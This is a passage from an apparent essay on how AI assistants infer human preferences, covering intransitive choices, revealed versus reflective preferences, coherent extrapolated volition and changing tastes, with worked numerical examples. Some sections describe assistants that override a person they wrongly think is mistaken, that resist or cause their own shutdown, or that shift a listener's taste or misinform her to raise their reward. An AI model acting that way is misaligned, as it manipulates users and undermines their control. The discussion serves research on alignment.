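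The disagreement goes beyond these two groups. *Risky decision making* (2016) finds very few truly intransitive people, if any, once it allows for errors. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) also use response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In two data sets, they find that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity can't come from transitive preferences plus noise, whatever form the noise takes.

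*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) reports that circular choices can even be the most common pattern when researchers design the options to produce them. The study's lotteries draw on a mathematical paradox. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B five times out of nine, B pays more than C equally often, and so does C compared with A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without making a mistake.

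It seems likely, then, that a minority of people have some truly circular preferences, mostly between options that are close in value.

### What a Boltzmann assistant infers from a circle

Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. This is more than two thirds, so no mix of transitive rankings can explain it. Random slips can't explain it either, because they pull each percentage towards 50%.

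For two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

To give 70%, β(u_A − u_B) must be about 0.85. The same goes for B over C and for C over A, so the three differences would have to add up to 2.54. But they always add up to zero:

(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0

The circular choices are symmetric across A, B and C, so the best compromise is to assign all three the same utility. The assistant concludes that the options are equally good and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair.

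As in the bakery and the café, more data only makes the assistant more confident in its mistake. After 100 choices from each pair, a model that predicted 70% would make the record about 50 billion times as probable as one that predicted 50%, but equal utilities, which predict 50%, still fit better than any other set. If the assistant also estimates β, as the robot arm of Bobu and colleagues did, it may find a value near zero, which is a useful warning but doesn't distinguish a person who chooses at random from one whose choices follow a clear pattern.

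An assistant that believes she is indifferent has no reason to ask her anything. It also sees no harm in choosing which two options to show her, although that choice largely decides what she gets. If A is slightly easier to arrange, the assistant will always provide A, which she would give up for C 70% of the time.

### When prices and choices disagree

Preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with nearly the same average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot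 in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or poor incentives explained the reversals, and repeated the experiment in 1979 with controls for such explanations. Without incentives, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. When real money depended on their answers, the figure rose to 70%. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11% without incentives and 13% with them.

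In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two thirds of these reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot, and only about a tenth to intransitive preferences. The reversals are still awkward for an assistant that combines several kinds of evidence about one θ, as Skalse and Abate recommend, because people's choices indicate that the safer bet is better and their prices indicate the reverse. The assistant's conclusion may then depend on which kind of evidence it has more of.

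### The Allais pattern

The French economist Maurice Allais described a conflict with the independence axiom in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky tested a version of it in 1979, in which 72 people made two hypothetical choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain (82% chose this) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) |
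| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) |

Give "nothing" a utility of zero. Preferring the certain amount in the first choice means that

u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.66 · u(2,400)

and subtracting 0.66 · u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 · u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500)

Preferring 2,500 in the second choice implies the opposite. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, which shouldn't change which option people prefer if independence holds. Yet 61% of people chose the popular option both times.

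An assistant that learned a person's preferences only from the first choice would pick the 34% chance of 2,400 for them in the second, an option most people reject. One could still describe both choices with a utility function by treating "nothing, when I could have had 2,400 for certain" as a separate outcome, worse than plain "nothing". But then the assistant has to learn how much people mind each outcome given everything else they could have had.

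### Undecided but not indifferent

Completeness fails when a person can't rank two options, even as equal. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job near her family and a job in the field she trained for. We can test whether she is indifferent by slightly improving one offer, say by adding €100 a year to the salary for the job near her family. If she valued the two jobs equally, she would now choose that one. If she still can't decide, even though she prefers that job with the extra money to the same job without it, the two jobs are incomparable for her. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

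The test needs care because she may be unable to tell similar values apart. Suppose she can't distinguish options whose values differ by σ or less. The two jobs then differ by at most σ, so if either is improved by more than 2σ, she will always prefer it. If she is still undecided after such an improvement, poor discernment isn't the explanation.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents such a person with several utilities. She prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. Suppose the job near her family scores 8 for closeness and 2 for interest, while the other job scores 3 and 7. Neither is better on both counts, and adding 0.1 to both of the first job's scores doesn't change this.

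If someone forces her to choose, she weighs closeness against interest, and her weighting may vary each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look like a person with a single utility who makes random errors, even though she is fully rational. The apparent errors are largest where her utilities conflict. If the weight on closeness averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, the improvement raises her chance of taking the first job from 50% to only 54%. But she always takes the improved first job over the unimproved one. Under a single utility, both comparisons involve the same gap of 0.1, so no single β fits both.

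An assistant that is sure of a person's utility will not defer to her if it expects her to make mistakes, so forcing her to choose can lead it to bypass her even if she has never made a mistake. Because people who compare language model outputs for training usually have to pick one, Benavoli and colleagues consider the procedure flawed from the start.

Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to have the assistant learn several utilities. They prove that leaving the decision to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility. But when the new option and the present situation are incomparable, acting without asking is not dominated either, so the theorem is no reason for the assistant to prefer asking. Deferring is still dominated if the person makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of her utilities.

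### Putting one thing before everything else

"Non-Archimedean" in the paper's title refers to giving up continuity. Benavoli and colleagues want an assistant that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown against a person's instructions, and otherwise does its work well. Suppose it gets 10 points for obeying the instruction and up to 3 points for each task. Obeying is worth more than three tasks, which total at most 9 points, but less than four tasks done perfectly, which total 12. Making the bonus infinite doesn't help, because every obedient plan then has the same infinite value, however well or badly the assistant does its work.

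The paper solves this by giving each plan two separate numbers, one for obedience and one for task value. The assistant compares plans by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. The paper proves that this method meets the requirements for any number of tasks.

The proof does not show that every safe assistant needs such a ranking, because a large enough finite bonus also works if the total value of the tasks has a limit. Benavoli and colleagues find the priority hard to learn from preference data and suggest that designers build it in instead.

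Absolute priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. The paper gives the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else. It could never drive to fetch a coffee, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. The researchers think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem. But if nearly everything an assistant does slightly affects the chance that it will receive and obey the instruction, the top priority will decide nearly every choice, and the assistant's tasks will hardly count.

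### Keeping, correcting or multiplying the utility

One could reply that a utility function is still a good enough approximation. The average winnings of Tversky's gambles differ by at most 37 cents, so an assistant that ranked them wrongly would do little damage. This reply is persuasive for small, everyday choices, where people's preferences often form cycles precisely because the options are so close. It is less persuasive for the two jobs. An assistant that treated her inability to decide as indifference would accept the job near her family for an extra €100, and would treat the question as too trivial to raise with her.

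Another reply treats the inconsistency as a mistake by the planner, with a consistent utility underneath. The student who thought he must have made a mistake would presumably agree. But the assistant then has to know which choice was the mistake. In the 70% circle, A is the best option if "C over A" was the error, B if "A over B" was, and C if "B over C" was. The data support all three equally, so the assistant needs another normative assumption to choose among them. Preference reversals raise the same problem, since either the prices or the choices could be the mistake.

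A set of utility functions is a more faithful model of people who can't decide than a single function is, but it requires new kinds of data and more learning from each person. It also leaves more decisions open, because the functions can disagree. If they ranked options independently, two would agree on half of all pairs, all five in a set of five on about 6%, and all ten in a set of ten on only 0.2%. Real considerations conflict less than that, but the assistant still needs a rule for the pairs on which they disagree, such as asking or leaving things as they are.

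Benavoli and colleagues also avoid assuming independence by learning the value of each whole gamble instead of calculating it from the outcomes. This allows for the Allais pattern, but the assistant can no longer work out a new gamble's value just from how much the person values each outcome.

Even a set of utilities can't represent every inconsistency. A person who acts on one utility at a time is like the professor whose rankings change, so this model still doesn't explain the 70% circle.

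## Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

People can make consistent choices and still leave an assistant unsure what they want. Suppose a woman orders cake at her café every day, whatever else is on offer. Her choices fit a utility function that ranks cake first, yet she often says she wants to eat less of it. On reflection, she might agree with what she says and put her health first. Or she might decide to keep ordering cake because she enjoys it, one slice does her little harm, and she complains about it mainly because her friends complain about theirs.

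Her revealed preference, the ranking an observer can infer from her choices, is for cake. Her stated preference, the ranking she reports, is for eating less. Her reflective preference is the ranking she would endorse after informed and careful thought, and nobody, including her, knows what it is yet.

The formal definition of an assistance game does not specify which of these preferences θ describes. Under the Boltzmann formula, θ in effect describes revealed preferences, because the formula equates what people choose most often with what they value most. An assistant that relies on it will learn the woman's revealed preference and keep ordering cake.

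### Samuelson's idea and Sen's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson laid the foundations of revealed preference theory in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by a shopper's utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases instead. Suppose apples and loaves cost €1 each, and a shopper with €10 buys eight apples and two loaves. She could have bought five of each, so she has revealed that she prefers the first basket. To be consistent, she must never buy five of each when she could afford the first basket. If loaves later cost €2 and she spends €15 on five of each, she breaks this rule, because eight apples and two loaves would have cost only €12. Anyone can check this from her receipts, without asking what she was thinking.

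AI researchers adopted the habit of inferring preferences from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this habit in inverse reinforcement learning, in the training of chatbots on human feedback, and in recommender systems that treat whatever holds a user's attention as rewarding to the user.

Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that economists were using "preference" both for whatever explains a person's choices and for what makes that person better off. He used the prisoner's dilemma to show that these can differ. Suppose two prisoners would each serve two years if both stay silent and ten if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves twenty. Each would serve less time by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a code against informing. An observer who infers preferences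 from choices will conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free. But each may want the shortest possible sentence, and both are better off for following the code, since otherwise they would both have confessed and served ten years.

Neither prisoner has made a mistake, so a better model of human error wouldn't help the observer. One could save the theory by adding a dislike of informing to each prisoner's utility function. The new function would predict their silence, but it would no longer measure how well things go for them.

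### Consuming more than one wants

A more familiar gap between what people do and what they want comes from impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

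Their mathematical model describes a user of an online platform who sees one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her deliberate self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* on average to the deliberate self until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. Every item also takes up time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere. On average, if she visits at all,

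items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the items she wanted to see, and the part with *p* covers those she saw only because impulse kept her there. Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content harder to put down:

| Probability that an item hooks her (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
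|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a visit would leave her worse off, so her deliberate self stops her from opening the app. Sessions are longest, at 20 items, just before that point, when her benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that maximises viewing always gives the user no benefit.

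Suppose the platform had instead kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* to 0.95, so that she stayed interested for longer. She would still have viewed 20 items, but her net benefit would have been 20. A platform that records only the length of her visits cannot tell the two cases apart, even if its owners care only about her welfare. An assistant in the same position would have the same problem.

Moreish content isn't always bad. If items that hook people are also worth more to them, engagement and user welfare rise together for a while before diverging. The model also suggests that a user's return the next day is better evidence of benefit than the length of her session, because only the deliberate self decides whether to visit. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and all their claims about welfare depend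 on that assumption.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this gap among Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

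Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm's ranking than with the chronological one, so their revealed preference was for the algorithm. By their stated preferences, the algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and its political tweets scored 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents.

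The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets they had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences were therefore partly for hearing less from those who disagreed with them. Some people might stand by that preference on reflection and others might be embarrassed by it, but the survey couldn't distinguish them.

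Milli and colleagues found a modest gap, which was clearest for politics. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third timeline also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, so it may not show what people would choose from all of Twitter.

### Economists on recovering true preferences

If choices can mislead, an economist who wants to measure people's welfare seems to need some way to correct those choices. But economists have also wanted to judge people's welfare by people's own standards. Thoma (2020) calls this an anti-paternalist ideal and describes how hard it is to follow when people's choices change with differences in context that shouldn't matter.

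Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still rely on people's choices but draw fewer conclusions from them. Roughly, their criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, but never takes soup when he could have cake. The criterion then ranks cake above soup but doesn't rank cake and fruit against each other.

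The criterion can handle circular choices. Suppose the man who picks flat A over B, B over C and C over A is offered all three and takes A. He has then never taken B when he could have had A, or C when he could have had B, so A ranks above B and B above C. But he did take A when he could have had C, so C does not rank above A, and the ranking is not circular. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions their ranking is never circular, and that no criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling people's choices.

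The criterion gives no answer whenever context changes what someone picks, which includes many of the cases where an assistant needs one. If someone carelessly chose soup over cake at a single lunch, the criterion would no longer rank cake above soup. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, such as setting aside choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Bernheim still prefers to define welfare by choice, because inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual difficulties.

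Other economists go further and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize this approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's actions, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

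The café example supports this criticism. The customer who takes whatever is at the front knows what cake and fruit taste like and what they do to his health. Seeing the cake up close makes him want it more, but he hasn't miscalculated. The idea of reasoning without error therefore doesn't determine which he would take. Infante and colleagues think policy should make it easier for people to choose, and should stop trying to satisfy purified preferences.

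This objection largely doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion, which uses only people's choices and not the reasons behind them. It applies more to the refined version, because someone has to decide which choices resulted from misunderstandings. That is easy when a customer misread the menu but hard when the customer was hungry.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purification, by distinguishing reasoning well from having coherent attitudes. On this account, an economist who purifies someone's preferences is asking what those preferences would look like if they were coherent, and needn't assume that there is already a rational agent inside the person. This answers the charge that purification relies on bad psychology, but an assistant would still have to decide which of the customer's conflicting choices to correct.

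*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that methods for identifying a person's real preferences differ mainly in whether they require those preferences to be independent of context or treat the person's choices as decisive. No method can do both when choices depend on context.

### Advice from a fully informed self

Philosophers have worked on the same problem under the name of full-information accounts of a person's good. Richard Brandt published an early version in 1979 and Peter Railton a well-known one in 1986. The reasoning behind such accounts runs roughly as follows:

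1. What is good for a person depends on what she wants, not on a standard that ignores her.
2. Wants that rest on ignorance or bad reasoning don't count.
3. Facts alone may not cure ignorance, because some options can be understood only by living through them.
4. A fully informed version of the person could compare all the lives open to her.
5. What is good for her is what this informed self would want for her.

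Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how objections to simpler accounts led to this one. Someone may want a powerful drug without knowing its long-term effects, so plain desire isn't a reliable guide to what is good for them. Knowing the facts about two films doesn't tell a person what effect they would have on her, so the account must include experience as well as facts. But the more the informed self knows, the less its own tastes suit the real person. A labourer's informed self might have studied mathematics and love proving theorems, but a hard theorem wouldn't necessarily be good for the labourer. Railton answers that the informed self should act as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

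Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because one informed self can't compare all the lives a person might lead. The forum essay *Against utilitarianism* outlines his argument. If the informed self hasn't lived the lives, it lacks information that only experience gives. If it lives them one after another, each life changes how it responds to the next. A woman who has eaten in the best restaurants for forty years will find a life of plain cooking dull, though she might have been very happy with it if it had come first. Ten possible lives can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and nothing determines which order is right. If the self forgets each life before starting the next, it may reach a different verdict each time, and the approach then needs a way to combine the verdicts.

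Rosati (1995) adds that some lives can be appreciated only by people with different characters. One of her examples, as Norlin (1995) summarizes it, is the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to take on one character and then the other, leaving it with no character of its own from which to prefer either. Sobel, quoted by Murphy (1999), makes the related point that the limits such accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

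These arguments are strongest against comparisons of whole lives, and much weaker in the case of cake, where the informed self need only know some medical facts and remember a few months without dessert. *Against utilitarianism* objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard that no way of making ethical decisions could meet. One of the essay's readers suggests that if some well-informed selves would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. Norlin thinks that Rosati has shown an ideal adviser to be puzzling but not impossible, and that her criticism doesn't apply to accounts that require only the information a person could take in. Brandt's account was close to this, since it required only available information.

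Living through an option can also distort a person's judgment of it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that opinion to count. He would rather use his present values to judge the addict's experiences from outside. That removes the problem of order, but it also gives up the claim that a person must live a life to judge it.

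**Why should the person listen?** Rosati's other objection is that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and her informed self's advice may not. A tactless woman's informed self needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. She may lack that empathy, and may be unmoved if her informed self advises tact. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order the chocolate pie. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati's related worry that such accounts can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. He counts a person's ideals among her present motives, so a woman who wishes she were kinder already has some reason to listen.

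Loeb (1995) explains why this problem recurs. Full-information accounts appeal to people because they tie a person's good to what can move her and require her to know what she is choosing. He argues that no single theory can fully satisfy both requirements. The more closely an adviser resembles the woman in the café, the more of her blind spots the adviser will share.

Shemmer notices a gap in Railton's definition of what is good for a person. An informed self might want a life of leisure for itself and hard labour for the real person. That would satisfy the definition, yet nobody would conclude that hard labour was good for her. The obvious repair is to require that the informed self be benevolent. But being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, so the definition would become circular.

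David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who holds that wants determine what is good should idealise them. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Better information would likewise help a person find an independent truth about her good, but these accounts deny that there is one. A defender can answer that people do care whether they would still want the same things if they were better informed. The woman at the café might well ask a doctor before deciding about cake. That seems a good enough reason for an assistant to take her informed wants seriously, though it makes their authority depend on her caring about being informed.

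### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied much the same idea to AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A follows Fred's decision but not what Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal is for humanity as a whole, and the AI would act only on wishes that people's extrapolated selves agree on, but most of the method also applies to one person.

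Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

The woman at the café has a muddled volition if she regrets the cake whenever she eats it and resents missing it whenever she doesn't. But the distance is short, because she would easily understand either verdict. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious as these quantities grow, and more cautious about causing things than about preventing them. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis,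 but it may have a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. When the uncertainty is too great, the AI should suspend its work or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Unlike the philosophers' accounts, the proposal can tolerate an incoherent adviser. Railton was defining a person's good, so incoherence would be fatal to his definition. An AI needs only a usable estimate, and it can treat disagreement between differently informed selves as a reason for caution. The remaining difficulty is how to compute the extrapolation. Yudkowsky doesn't explain this in his essay, where he describes the step from a model of Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he came to regard the essay as obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it conflated the starting procedure for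 an AI with a picture of a good world to live in.

He does give a rule for humans that an ordinary assistant could follow. A helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's view of what he wants.

### Aiming at the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but they think preferences of any kind are the wrong final target. They argue that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, so a preference is better treated as evidence about those. Their example is the data that companies use to train chatbots. Someone who marks one answer as more helpful than another is usually judging how well each answer meets a standard of helpfulness, not expressing a wish of her own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving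 Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that such judgements record a standard at one moment and don't update automatically after the system is in use.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an AI system with the standards that suit its role. For a narrow task, such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade quality against price, and a single reward function can work well. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what someone wants or carry a preference from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about the answer. It gives weight to the person's lasting values even where they conflict with an immediate request, and it won't help the person harm others.

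This settles some cases that the three kinds of preference leave open. A waiter who refused to bring the woman her cake, or who lectured her, would be overstepping. A dietitian she had hired to help her eat less would be failing her by ordering it. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the waiter and the dietitian have agreed to do different things.

The proposal helps less when the assistant's role is vague. An assistant that books her travel, answers her letters and orders her lunch acts partly as a waiter and partly as a dietitian. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance, and that the assistant will still have to learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help in light of them. Someone therefore still has to decide which evidence about those preferences to trust.

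### Letting θ stand for reflective preference

An assistance game can accommodate much of this without changing its formal structure. Its designers can let θ describe what the person would endorse on reflection, and treat everything she does as evidence about θ, including what she says and what she regrets. They then need a human model for each kind of evidence.

Suppose one visit to the café goes like this: the woman takes cake, says she ought to cut down, and regrets the cake that afternoon. The assistant starts with even odds on whether she would endorse health or pleasure on reflection. Its designers assume the following, and treat the three pieces of evidence as independent once θ is given:

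| What she does | If she would endorse health | If she would endorse pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the cake | 70% | 90% |
| Says she should cut down | 80% | 40% |
| Regrets it afterwards | 60% | 20% |

The odds in favour of health become

(0.7 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 4.7

which is a probability of 82%. The Boltzmann assistant, which looked only at the choice, would have been 88% sure of the opposite.

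Such an assistant would also behave differently while it was still unsure of θ. It would have a reason to ask how she felt about yesterday's lunch, which would be pointless if θ were only what she tends to choose. It would also have a reason to give her accurate information and time to think, because her answers would then be better evidence, but it would have to do so without steering her towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

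The drawback is that the table's figures for words and regret depend on the designer's judgment in a way that the figure for how often customers take cake does not. Suppose another designer thinks that people talk of cutting down, and feel guilty afterwards, because of social pressure that they would disregard if they thought clearly. She enters the same percentage in both columns in each of the last two rows. Only the choice then affects the result, and the probability of health falls to 44%.

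Records of thousands of customers would not settle the two designers' disagreement. The records might show that people who complain about cake also tend to regret it, and how often. Both designers could accept these figures and still disagree about whether these people would turn against cake on reflection, because the records don't contain anyone's reflective preference. Any link between the evidence and θ is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

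Designers could try to get closer to customers' reflective preferences by giving some of them the medical facts, letting them live without cake for a month and with it for another, and then asking what they endorse. Their answers would be far better evidence than a remark at the counter, but they would still be stated preferences, given after one particular course of reflection. Sobel's problem of order would also return on a small scale, since customers who began with the month of cake might answer differently from those who ended with it. If the order made no difference, the designers would have good reason to rely on the answers. Otherwise, the assistant would need to know which order counts, and it couldn't learn this from the customers' answers.

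## Preferences that change and preferences of several people

Whichever kind of preference θ stands for, the basic assistance game assumes that θ never changes and that it belongs to one person. But people's tastes change, sometimes because of what an assistant shows them, and most assistants affect more than one person.

### Learning what one likes

Behaviour can change while θ stays the same. A woman who has just moved to a new town may try a different restaurant every night until she finds a favourite. Her tastes don't change, but she is still learning which restaurant suits them. An assistant that treats her first week of choices as nearly optimal will misread her tastes.

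*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about someone like this from her actions, without seeing her rewards. It considers two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well by copying her last action. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she loses 5 points in total while finding her favourite restaurant, the observer loses at most 6.

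The observer may still learn nothing about the other restaurants. Suppose she goes to the same place every night from the start. She has made no mistakes, whether she would hate all the others or like them just as much. When the restaurant closes, the assistant can't tell how much she minds or where to send her instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every method of inference fails in this way for some no-regret learner, however long the assistant watches.

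The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of each reward, and her estimates approach the truth over time. She never stops making mistakes, and how often she makes each one shows how bad she thinks it is. Suppose β = 2 and she settles into eating at restaurant A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Then A is worth ln(60/30)/2 ≈ 0.35 more to her than B, and B is worth ln(30/10)/2 ≈ 0.55 more than C. The observer doesn't need to know when she stopped exploring, because her early choices make up a shrinking share of the record.

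This guarantee is weak for restaurants she rarely visits, and it requires the observer to know β. It also assumes that her estimates eventually become perfect, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people with limited reasoning ability. They conjecture, but have not yet proved, that the observer can predict her settled pattern of choices at a similar rate.

### Coming to like something else

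Suppose a woman listens to pop for a year and then mostly to jazz. She may have been looking for something like jazz all along, or her taste may have changed, and her choices would look the same either way. If she was still learning what she liked, the assistant should discount her early choices as mistakes, but if her taste changed, playing her pop was right at the time. The difference matters most if the assistant introduced her to jazz, because it either helped her find what she wanted or changed what she wanted.

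In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think that if a person wants something different only because her beliefs have changed or she has just eaten, this generally shouldn't count as a change in preferences. But they doubt that anyone can decide which changes count without making value judgements. For example, designers might have to score outcomes by what the person would think if her beliefs were correct, since otherwise the assistant could raise its score by misinforming her.

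Suppose an assistant can play music that suits a listener's present taste, which is worth 0.6 points a day. If it plays her a different kind of music for 30 days, her taste will change, and it can then serve the new taste at 0.9 points a day. By her present taste, the new music is worth only 0.2 points a day. Over a year, leaving her taste alone is worth 219 points. Changing it is worth 73 points if we score the whole year by her present taste, and 328.5 if we score it by her later taste. Whether changing her taste is better therefore depends on which taste we use to score the year.

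If designers let θ vary and have the assistant add up each day's reward according to her preferences that day, changing her taste gains 307.5 points overall, so the assistant does it. The change loses 12 points over the first 30 days and gains 0.3 points on each later day, so it breaks even after 70 days. An assistant that plans only two months ahead would therefore not change her taste.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible tastes and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Such an assistant also makes preferences depend on past play, so the guarantee in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* no longer holds.

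In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that social media already works like this. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can do better by changing their preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls this a bold and surprising claim. The theorem supports Russell's claim about the incentive, but it can't show that any particular algorithm has found and used such a strategy.

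### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have when preferences change. The table applies each to the listener, assuming her taste would stay the same if the assistant did not influence it.

| Objective | What it maximises | Advice for the listener | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day's reward by that day's taste | Change her taste, given over 70 days | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
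| Final | All rewards by the last taste | Change it | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Initial | All rewards by the first taste | Leave it | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Rewards by the tastes she would have had without the assistant | Leave it | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, with no influence on taste allowed | Leave it | May leave almost nothing the assistant can do |
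| Myopic | The next step only | Leave it | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged | All rewards by one taste chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous (ParetoUD) | Any plan that no possible taste ranks below having no assistant, and that can't improve by one taste without losing by another | Leave it, or mix in some new music | May rule out all help |

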